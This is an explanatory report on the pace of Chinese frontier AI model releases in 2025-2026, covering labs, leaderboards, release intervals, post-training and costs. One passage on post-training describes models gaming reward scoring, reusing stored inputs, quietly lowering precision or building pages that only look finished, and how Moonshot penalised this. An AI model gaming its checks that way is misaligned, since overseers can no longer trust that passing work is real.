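# The pace of Chinese frontier model releases in 2025-2026 and why leaderboard leads change within weeks

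## The labs, their models and the public leaderboards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best publicly measured capability on the day it comes out. At the beginning of 2025, nearly all such models came from US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one Chinese release, DeepSeek-R1, was about to make headlines around the world. By December 2026, more than half a dozen Chinese companies were steadily releasing strong models. Over the same period, first place on the public leaderboards, which rank AI models, began to change hands within weeks, whereas one model used to hold it for a year. Chinese releases can't be the whole explanation for the turnover at the very top, because US models still hold the first places overall.

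### How a lab makes a model

The work has two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to its model card. The earlier GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue a text convincingly but does not reliably follow instructions or complete tasks.

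Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to work through tasks of many steps. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Z.ai states in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training, including a 50% improvement on the company's own coding benchmark. An in-house benchmark is weak evidence alone, but Anthropic's security researchers also found a jump when they gave several models 100 tasks in exploiting software flaws. According to results quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program's execution, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of trials and Anthropic's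 Claude Mythos Preview in 6%.

A point release is an update to an existing model, usually on the same base, so a model with a higher version number may not have a new base. A lab's flagship is its strongest general-purpose model, not one of its small or specialised ones.

Most of the large Chinese models of 2026 have a mixture-of-experts design. Many layers of such a network contain a set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, those used for a given token, roughly determine how much computation each token requires. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and activates 40 billion, about 5%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, activates a much smaller share, as few as 8 to 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek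 Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). The reported total of 2.4 trillion parameters for Alibaba's newest model (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*) is therefore a poor guide to what the model costs to run.

Z.ai has since increased the computation per token without adding parameters. Its GLM-5.4 passes each token through the same group of layers several times, which makes the network deeper, according to the company's description in *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026). Z.ai estimates that the model is comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters.

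Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much they do through a setting called reasoning effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot AI, has three levels (low, medium and max), while Tencent's Hy4 Preview offers only "high" or no reasoning. More reasoning tends to improve answers to hard questions, but every token adds time and expense. A September version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max took an average of 43 minutes and about $10 per task in one independent test suite, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, uses 35% fewer tokens at high effort and costs about 60% less per task, in the tests cited in Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of AI news in November.

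The last basic distinction is between open and closed weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines, while customers can use a closed model only through an app or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests, with usage billed by the token. Open weights can still be unwieldy or come with conditions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and its licence requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Developers may also publish the weights after the model launches. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to paying users in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set.

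### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 25 days after its general model V3 (DeepSeek, 2025). It made R1 by training V3's base model further, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, until the model reasoned at length before replying. OpenAI had introduced the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but kept the weights closed and the full reasoning hidden. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, along with a paper on the method.

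DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 performed about equally on DeepSeek's own tests. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, and o1 solved 79.2%. These results overstate how close DeepSeek was to the best models, because OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, in December 2024. Still, no Chinese lab had come so close to a leading US model with a model it released for free.

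Financial markets reacted a week later. On 27 January 2025, shares of Nvidia, the US company that makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by about 17%. The drop erased nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer than expected.

R1's effects lasted longer inside China. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), by Hugging Face, the US company that runs the main site for sharing open models, describes R1 as the catalyst for other companies' decisions. Tencent first built DeepSeek's model into its consumer products, then released more open models of its own from May 2025. Baidu, whose chief executive had spoken against open source, opened its Ernie 4.5 series. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax changed course within months, and companies that had previously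 only made applications, among them Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, began to train models. Some of this would probably have happened without R1, and Hugging Face has an interest in presenting open models as influential. The evidence for R1's influence is strongest for Tencent, because it used R1 before expanding its own releases.

### The Chinese labs in December 2026

Ten companies develop most of the models relevant to this report. Some are start-ups whose main business is models, and others are large technology groups that can fund model training with revenue from shopping, advertising, games or phones.

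| Lab (model name) | Type of company | Flagship, or model family where no single flagship is confirmed | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up, Hangzhou | V4.1-Flash (10 September, updated 17 October); the larger V4-Pro dates from August | V4-Pro open; V4.1-Flash unconfirmed |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | E-commerce and cloud group | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | Closed |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Start-up, Beijing | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October) | Closed at launch, with a promise to open them by 4 November |
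| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM) | Start-up with listed shares | GLM-5.4 (23 November) | Closed at launch; opening planned |
| MiniMax | Start-up | M3; a preview of M3.1-Flash followed in September | M3 open |
| ByteDance (Seed, Doubao) | Social media and app group | Doubao family | Selected models open |
| Tencent (Hy) | Games and messaging group | Hy4 Preview (29 August) | Open |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Phone and electronics maker | MiMo-V2 family | Open |
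| StepFun (Step) | Start-up, Shanghai | Step family | Some models open |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Search company | Ernie family, with a new model in November | Ernie 4.5 series open |

DeepSeek's flagship is not necessarily its largest model. Peng calls V4.1-Flash the company's new flagship, while China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) presents it as the smaller model. Both descriptions are fair. V4.1-Flash has about a third of V4-Pro's 1.7 trillion parameters, but it is newer, and DeepSeek reports that it beats some rivals' flagships.

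Entries in the table can go out of date within days. The most recent launches came from Alibaba and Z.ai. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and launched the model five days later. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November and opened the API to developers on 2 December at the previous model's price, as IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported. The company has already announced that its next model will be significantly larger and arrive soon, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

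The last column changed during the autumn, when Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all launched their newest flagships without downloadable weights. In February, Hugging Face had expected open source to remain the dominant approach among Chinese labs for the near future, and for much of the year it did. Alibaba's Max line had been closed since it began in January 2025, but Qwen3.8-Max was released with weights in August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen4-Max is closed again, and Alibaba plans to open only the small and medium models of the new generation, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Z.ai cites safety and wants to finish hardening GLM-5.4 against misuse before releasing its weights.

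The list of labs is also still changing. In October, Osawa wrote in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had started to develop language models. Osawa compared this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all doing so in the United States.

### The leaderboards and the order at the top

Models are compared mainly on three public leaderboards. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, and rates models using people's votes between two anonymous answers. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Version 5.0.1, described in the company's *AI Trends*, uses nine scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, statistically fits a single capability scale to results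 from many benchmarks.

An Intelligence Index score means little without its date and version, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests with harder ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 53 in August 2026, but in September the unchanged model scored 36 on version 4.3 at the same reasoning effort. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of V4-Pro, despite having 27 billion parameters to V4-Pro's 1.7 trillion. Effort settings also affect rankings. In July, Kimi K3 ranked above DeepSeek's V4-Flash in its normal listing, but at low effort it at best matched V4-Flash.

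With that caution, the order on the Index through the autumn is clear enough. On version 4.3 in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points, according to an Artificial Analysis post that The Code archived. Four more US models stood between them and the best Chinese ones:

| Model | Company | Score, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
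| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44 |

Moonshot then overtook most of that field. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Willison noted that no model with open or promised weights had scored so highly against the frontier before. Kimi K3 had entered the Index in third place in July (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2026), but by September six US models were ahead of it. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November, and at the start of December US companies still held the top places overall.

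Results on single tests are more mixed. Alibaba's own charts, which Stan cites, show Qwen4-Max beating Claude Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on the coding test DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents using a command line, Opus 5.5 beats Qwen4-Max by 59.6 to 48.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beats both with 67.2. A Chinese lab can therefore truthfully advertise a win over a leading US model even while US models lead the combined rankings.

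## How often Chinese labs release, counted lab by lab

The number of models a lab has released depends heavily on what counts as a release. DeepSeek's *Change Log*, a dated list of changes to the company's API, has 13 entries for new or updated models between 20 January 2025 and 17 October 2026, or one every 53 days on average. Only five of the 13 were for new flagships, which came about 150 days apart. DeepSeek applied a stricter standard on its page of released models, *Transparency*, which listed only V3.2 and V4 in April 2026.

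### What counts as a release

This section counts a release when a lab launches a new flagship under a new version number, whether or not it has a new base model. It doesn't count dated snapshots, which are existing models with further training and a date in their names, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 of 28 May 2025. Release dates are launch dates, even if the lab published the weights later or not at all.

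Any such rule excludes some real progress. R1-0528 doesn't count, although in DeepSeek's own tests it solved 87.5% of the 2025 AIME problems, up from 70.0% for the original R1. Neither does V3.1-Terminus, which mostly stopped the model from mixing Chinese into English answers and printing stray characters. V4.1-Flash does count, despite its size, because it beats V4-Pro on most of the tests that DeepSeek reports for both. It leads 90.6 to 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while V4-Pro leads 42.7 to 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, without tools.

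Previews are the main difficulty in dating releases. DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April 2026 and launched the finished V4-Pro on 13 August. The intervals before and after V4 are 144 and 139 days if it is dated to April, or 255 and 28 days if it is dated to August. The average is the same, but the August date makes it look as if DeepSeek suddenly sped up. The table below uses April because DeepSeek does. For the same reason, it dates V3.2 to 1 December 2025 rather than to the experimental version of 29 September.

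Counting both a preview and its finished version roughly halves a lab's apparent interval between releases. Tencent previewed Hy3 in late April 2026, released it on 6 July, previewed Hy4 on 29 August and released that on 4 November. Counting all four events gives an interval of about two months, while counting only the finished models gives about four. Alibaba launched a preview that had no finished version. In its April 2026 post *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, Alibaba Cloud described the model as still under active development, and its next Max model was Qwen3.7-Max. The table omits the preview because including it would split a 92-day interval in two.

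The count also depends on whether it uses launch dates or weights dates. Qwen3.8-Max has at least three plausible dates. Willison was already using it on 20 July 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced its launch on 3 August, and the Qwen team published the weights on 12 August. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights on 5 November. A count by weights would omit closed models, including Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba's last two flagships would be Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, 177 days apart. Qwen4 would appear only as a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose release TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported on 4 December, 18 days after Qwen4-Max launched.

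### The dated record

Most of the dates below come from the labs' own lists: DeepSeek's change log, Z.ai's *New Released*, MiniMax's *Models* and the Qwen team's page for its open models. Several of the 2025 dates for Moonshot and Alibaba come from an Epoch AI data table. The date for Qwen3.7-Max is from Releasebot's *Qwen Release Notes*, which collects Alibaba's announcements, and the date for GLM-5.4 is from Willison's *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*.

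| Lab | Flagship | Launch | Days since the lab's previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | K2 | July 2025 | – |
| Moonshot | K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | about 4 months |
| Moonshot | K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 |
| Moonshot | K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 |
| Moonshot | K3 | 16 July 2026 | 87 |
| Moonshot | K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 99 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | – |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 213 |
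| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 102 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 24 April 2026 | 144 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 139 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | 52 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 54 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 18 August 2026 | 63 |
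| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | 97 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | about 3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | 148 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | 16 February 2026 | 145 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 92 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 76 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 105 |
| MiniMax | Text-01 | 15 January 2025 | – |
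| MiniMax | M2 | 27 October 2025 | 285 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 | 22 December 2025 | 56 |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 52 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 34 |
| MiniMax | M3 | 1 June 2026 | 75 |

Some of these dates are uncertain by a few days. Z.ai's list dates GLM-5.2 to 16 June, but subscribers to its coding service had the model on 13 June. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the announcement of GLM-5.3 to 14 August, four days before the date on Z.ai's list. Using the earliest known date for each model would change the intervals between Z.ai's releases by no more than four days.

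The 285-day interval for MiniMax is a bigger problem because the company's list leaves out M1, a reasoning model from June 2025 that would split it into two intervals of about four and a half to five months. M3.1 Flash, from 19 October 2026, is on the list but not in the table because MiniMax presents it as an efficient model for everyday work rather than a successor to M3. By this count, MiniMax had gone 187 days without a new flagship by 5 December.

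### Moonshot's quarterly rhythm

Moonshot comes closest to a fixed schedule. From K2 Thinking onwards, its releases came 82, 83, 87 and 99 days apart, an average of 88. K3's release date fits a 17 July post on Willison's blog that quotes the model's replies. If releases are dated by when the weights were published, the last two intervals grow to 98 and about 101 days.

Moonshot released K2.7 Code on 12 June 2026, between K2.6 and K3. *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, on systems-analysis.ru, describes it as a version of K2.6 specialised for programming. Cloudflare, which hosts the model, lists a gain of 21.8% over K2.6 on one of Moonshot's own coding tests, with 30% fewer reasoning tokens, in *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026). K2.7 Code belongs with the specialised releases, because the list of research posts on Moonshot's Kimi site has an entry for each of the six Moonshot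 models in the table but none for K2.7 Code. There is a case for counting it, since coding is a large part of what customers pay for. The gaps between releases would then be 82, 83, 53, 34 and 99 days, and the average would fall to 70.

Moonshot's evenly spaced releases required very different amounts of work. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2.6 kept the same architecture. K3 had a new architecture and 2.8 trillion parameters, up from K2's one trillion, while K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Yet the interval before K3 was 12 days shorter than the interval before K3.1 Pro. Work on a model can begin long before the previous one comes out, so release intervals don't measure how long a lab took to build each model.

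The labs release new generations infrequently. About a year passed between K2 and K3. DeepSeek took 484 days to go from V3, released in December 2024, to V4, and Alibaba took 566 days to go from Qwen3 to Qwen4-Max. Z.ai has not released a new generation since GLM-5 in February. Most releases are numbered updates between generations, which are quicker to make.

### Has the pace increased?

The claim of acceleration can mean that each lab releases more often, or that the labs together do. The same 32 flagships give different answers:

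| Period | Flagships from the five labs | Average spacing across the labs | Median interval within a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 4 | 45 days | too few to say |
| July–December 2025 | 10 | 18 days | about 110 days |
| January–June 2026 | 11 | 16 days | 75 days |
| July–5 December 2026 | 7 | 23 days | 97 days |

The last column counts each interval in the period when it ended. The first row is too low because Z.ai's list begins in July 2025, the Moonshot series here begins with K2, and MiniMax's M1 is missing. These gaps account for some of the jump in mid-2025.

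Individual labs shortened their intervals between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Alibaba's went from 148 and 145 days to 92, and MiniMax was releasing a new version every five to eight weeks by the winter. But for Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, the latest completed interval is longer than the one before it, and DeepSeek's is only five days shorter. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese labs have kept getting faster throughout 2026, though it doesn't establish a lasting slowdown, because each lab has so few intervals that one late model can change its median a lot.

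Counting every model release can make a lab seem to produce flagships faster than it does. DeepSeek's change log has four model entries in the 41 days from 31 July to 10 September 2026: an updated V4-Flash, the finished V4-Pro, an experimental model with vision and V4.1-Flash. Only the last was a new flagship. Customers may still care about the others, since DeepSeek reports that the updated V4-Flash performed far better than the April preview of V4-Pro.

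The change in the number of labs is clearer. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a review of the first quarter, named two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among those that had joined the big US labs near the frontier. A year later, all ten leading open-weight models came from Chinese labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The top three, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, all came out in the same week in April.

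### How staggered releases add up

If *k* labs each release a flagship every *T* days, together they release one every *T*/*k* days on average. Two labs on a 90-day cycle average a release every 45 days, and six average one every 15 days, though no individual lab releases more often. When the labs have different intervals, their rates add, so the field produces 1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂ + … + 1/*T*ₖ releases a day, and the average wait between releases is one divided by that sum.

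The actual numbers are close to those in this example. From July 2025 to June 2026, the five labs in the table launched 21 flagships, an average of one every 87 days per lab, or one every 17 days across all five. Counting Tencent, Xiaomi and the other labs outside the table would shorten the interval further.

*T*/*k* is only an average, so releases need not arrive at regular intervals. Suppose six labs each release exactly every 90 days, starting on random days. The chance that the gap between one release and the next exceeds *x* days is then (1 − *x*/*T*)^(*k*−1). About 13% of gaps would be longer than 30 days, and about 25% would be shorter than five. Crowded weeks and quiet months would therefore occur even if the labs ignored each other. Z.ai and MiniMax launched flagships on the same day twice, on 22 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. The second date belongs to a cluster before the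 Lunar New Year that is hard to attribute to chance, but the first may be a coincidence.

Park (2026), in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, confuses the pace of individual labs with the pace of the field. The article, on the machine-written news site Forkast, claims that the release cycle has shrunk from quarterly to closer to monthly. Its evidence is four models released between 27 July and 25 August 2026: Kimi K3, an updated DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Because each came from a different lab, they can't show that any lab's cycle has shortened. Four labs on a quarterly cycle would together produce a release every 22 or 23 days. The list also dates models by the release of their weights, which puts K3 in the window even though it launched 11 days earlier, and two of the four models are not flagships. By the rule used here, the same window contains two flagships,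 Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3.

### US labs by the same rule

Quarterly releases were normal in the industry before most of these Chinese labs reached the frontier. In early 2025 Artificial Analysis observed that labs had typically been releasing new frontier models on a three-month cycle, and that releases were becoming more frequent. Epoch AI's dates for 2025 allow a direct comparison:

| Company | Flagships in 2025 | Days between them |
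|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (13 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 113, 98, 28 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 87, 75, 111 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | 238 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (17 February), Grok 4 (9 July) | 142 |

The median of these eight intervals is about 105 days, compared with 102 for the nine Chinese intervals that ended in 2025. Both samples are small and the rule leaves room for judgement, but there is no sign here that Chinese labs released flagships faster than US labs that year. Counting more models would make the US labs look faster. Epoch AI rates Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model released on 29 September, above Opus 4.1, and counting it would split Anthropic's last interval into 55 and 56 days. Google looks slow only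 because the rule excludes updates to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released four versions of that model in 84 days, three of them previews.

US labs kept up the pace in 2026. Anthropic followed Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, the last of which was out by 23 October. Those five releases took at most 333 days, an average of one every 67 days or less, not counting Anthropic's separate Fable line. Moonshot averaged 88 days between releases over almost the same period. Google released models even faster in the autumn, when Gemini 4 Neon became its fourth in seven weeks. That count includes every model, flagship or not, so the fair comparison is with DeepSeek's four entries in 41 days.

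The pace of a single lab is therefore not unique to China, but the number of Chinese labs keeping it up has grown. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis counted five big US labs at or near the frontier and only two Chinese ones. By the spring of 2026, at least six Chinese labs were releasing models close to the frontier, each on its own schedule.

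## How one base model yields several releases, and what scarce chips allow

Most of the releases counted above update a base model the lab already had. Pretraining a large base model ties up thousands of chips for weeks, so a lab tries to get several models out of each one. Technical reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot describe the later training in enough detail to follow it from the first task to the finished product.

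### From a set of tasks to a finished model

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems and a way to score each attempt. Scoring is easiest when a program can do it, for example by checking the answer to a math problem or running tests on code. For work with no single right answer, such as an essay, DeepSeek writes rubrics that list what a good answer needs, and the model being trained grades attempts against them. Training improves the model's grading as well as its answers, so DeepSeek needs few human ratings, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the April preview of V4.

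The scoring also has to penalise cheating, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns points. When Moonshot trained K3 to write faster programs for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, it marked down tricks such as reusing stored inputs or quietly lowering numerical precision. A web page that failed to build, or only looked finished, earned nothing. These details come from *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of Moonshot's technical report and published code.

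A model learning to repair software also has to run commands, so each attempt gets a sandbox, an isolated simulated computer that the model can safely break. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once in a single cluster. Moonshot created 51.2 million while training and testing K3, and gave each its own small virtual machine because lighter designs crashed under aggressive agents. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next step, so Moonshot's system saves its state in 133 milliseconds, frees its memory and processor, and later restores it in 49 milliseconds. MiniMax trains its models in more than 200,000 environments, according to *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), a review of the Chinese models released that February. A lab can reuse most of this infrastructure for its next model.

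The training itself begins with specialists. DeepSeek copies the base model once for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, and trains each copy on good examples before starting reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's score, *r*ᵢ, with the scores of the whole group:

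*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and answers with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the other two score 0, *A*ᵢ is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four are right, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs harder tasks each time its model improves.

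Moonshot trained nine specialist models for K3, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort. Each problem came with a token budget, and an answer that exceeded it scored −1. Moonshot started with the largest budget and lowered it in steps to produce the lower-effort models.

Attempts at agent tasks vary widely in length, and chips sit idle if every batch has to wait for its longest attempt. Z.ai and MiniMax avoid this by generating attempts separately from training. Moonshot pauses unfinished attempts and resumes them in the next round. Either way, some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the training has to correct for that. DeepSeek records every token as it is generated, so an attempt can continue after a hardware failure. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would bias the model toward short answers, because those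 are more likely to finish before an interruption.

The lab then merges the specialists into one model. DeepSeek uses more than ten of them as teachers for a single student, in a process called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the training adjusts its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teachers. In the formula, π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the *i*th teacher, *w*ᵢ is that teacher's weight, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

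L(θ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

The student practises on text it generates, so the corrections address mistakes it actually makes. Moonshot's version matches the teacher to each answer's field and effort level. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, merges five specialists into its coding model in broadly the same way, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). All these teachers are the lab's own models, not a competitor's.

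Merging makes frequent releases easier because teams can improve different specialists at the same time. DeepSeek mixed the fields in one stage of reinforcement learning for V3.2, then replaced that stage in V4. The company credits its new training systems with "substantially accelerating the iteration cycle for model releases", but gives no figure for the time saved.

Some preparation for launch happens during training too. V4 stores its experts' weights in four bits each, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. DeepSeek trains the model with these weights compressed, so that it behaves in training as it will for customers.

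Models now do part of this engineering. An early version of K3 did most of the team's work on GPU programs late in K3's development, according to Kimi (2026). MiniMax reported in February that its M2.5 wrote 80% of the company's newly committed code. Both claims are self-reported, and neither company says how much sooner a model came out as a result.

### What updates added to V3 and K2

DeepSeek built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on the base it had trained for V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Epoch AI scored the March 2025 version of V3 at 136.5 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, R1 at 139.3, R1's May update at 141.8, V3.1 at 138.5 and V3.2 at 144.6. That is a gain of about eight points from V3 to V3.2. V3.1's lower score may not reflect a real decline, because its uncertainty range of 135 to 143 includes both R1 scores. DeepSeek also extended the base between releases,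 with about 840 billion tokens of extra pretraining for V3.1, under 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. For V3.2, it reduced the computation needed for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B allows a cleaner comparison. Its April 2025 version scored 139.4, and the reasoning version released 87 days later, in July, scored 145.3 with the same number of parameters. The uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Further training produced a large gain of almost six points in that time.

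Moonshot's K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 all have about one trillion parameters and activate 32 to 33 billion of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot reported 84.5% for K2 Thinking and 87.6% for K2.5. DeepSeek's comparison table lists K2.6 at 90.5%. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the K3 technical report, gives 93.5% for K3, which has a new and much larger base. Each step added about three points, whether or not the base was new. Scores on this test are now close to the maximum, though, and K3's advantage over K2.6 is clearer on other tests. K3 scored 43.5% against 36.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and 91.2% against 83.2% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. The companies' test settings differ, so a gap of a point or two would mean little.

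Moonshot roughly doubled the computation spent on its K2 base model to make K2.5, despite the small change in version number, and kept the same architecture. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K2's pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and the 15 trillion further tokens of text and images for K2.5 added another 2.9 × 10²⁴. The resulting model could understand images and divide a task among several copies of itself working in parallel, which *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls Agent Swarm. Moonshot measured delays up to 4.5 times shorter with Agent Swarm than with a single agent.

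K3.1 Pro is a purer example of an update through post-training, with joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to Kimi. It scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, a modest rise from K3's 55.95%. The rise on the Intelligence Index was larger, at 11 points between September and October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra kept the same scores over those months, so a change in the scale is unlikely to explain the jump.

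Knowledge of facts is harder to add this way. DeepSeek compared its base models before any post-training:

| Test | What it measures | V3.2 base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | Facts recalled from memory | 27.1 | 62.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual answers | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 63.9 | 59.2 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 87.6 | 87.5 |

The new base scored about twice as high on factual knowledge but was no better at the puzzles and slightly worse on this programming test. Post-training produced much of the remaining improvement. The finished V4-Pro solved 31.7% of the problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition when it answered directly, and 95.2% at maximum reasoning effort. The smaller V4-Flash nearly matched it on a coding test, with 91.6% against 93.5%, but scored 34.1% against 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified, which tests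 factual knowledge. A lab can therefore use one base for a year to sell models that get better at coding and agent work, but their factual knowledge will improve much less.

### What pretraining and post-training cost

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed breakdown of V3's training costs. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, extending the model's context window took another 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total was $5.576 million. This covers only the final run and excludes salaries, experiments, failed attempts and chip purchases, so it is a poor guide to the cost of running a lab like DeepSeek.

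DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025 that turning V3's base into R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour. Within a year, the cost of post-training rose from 0.2% of the pretraining cost for V3 to 5.5% for R1 and, according to DeepSeek, more than 10% for V3.2.

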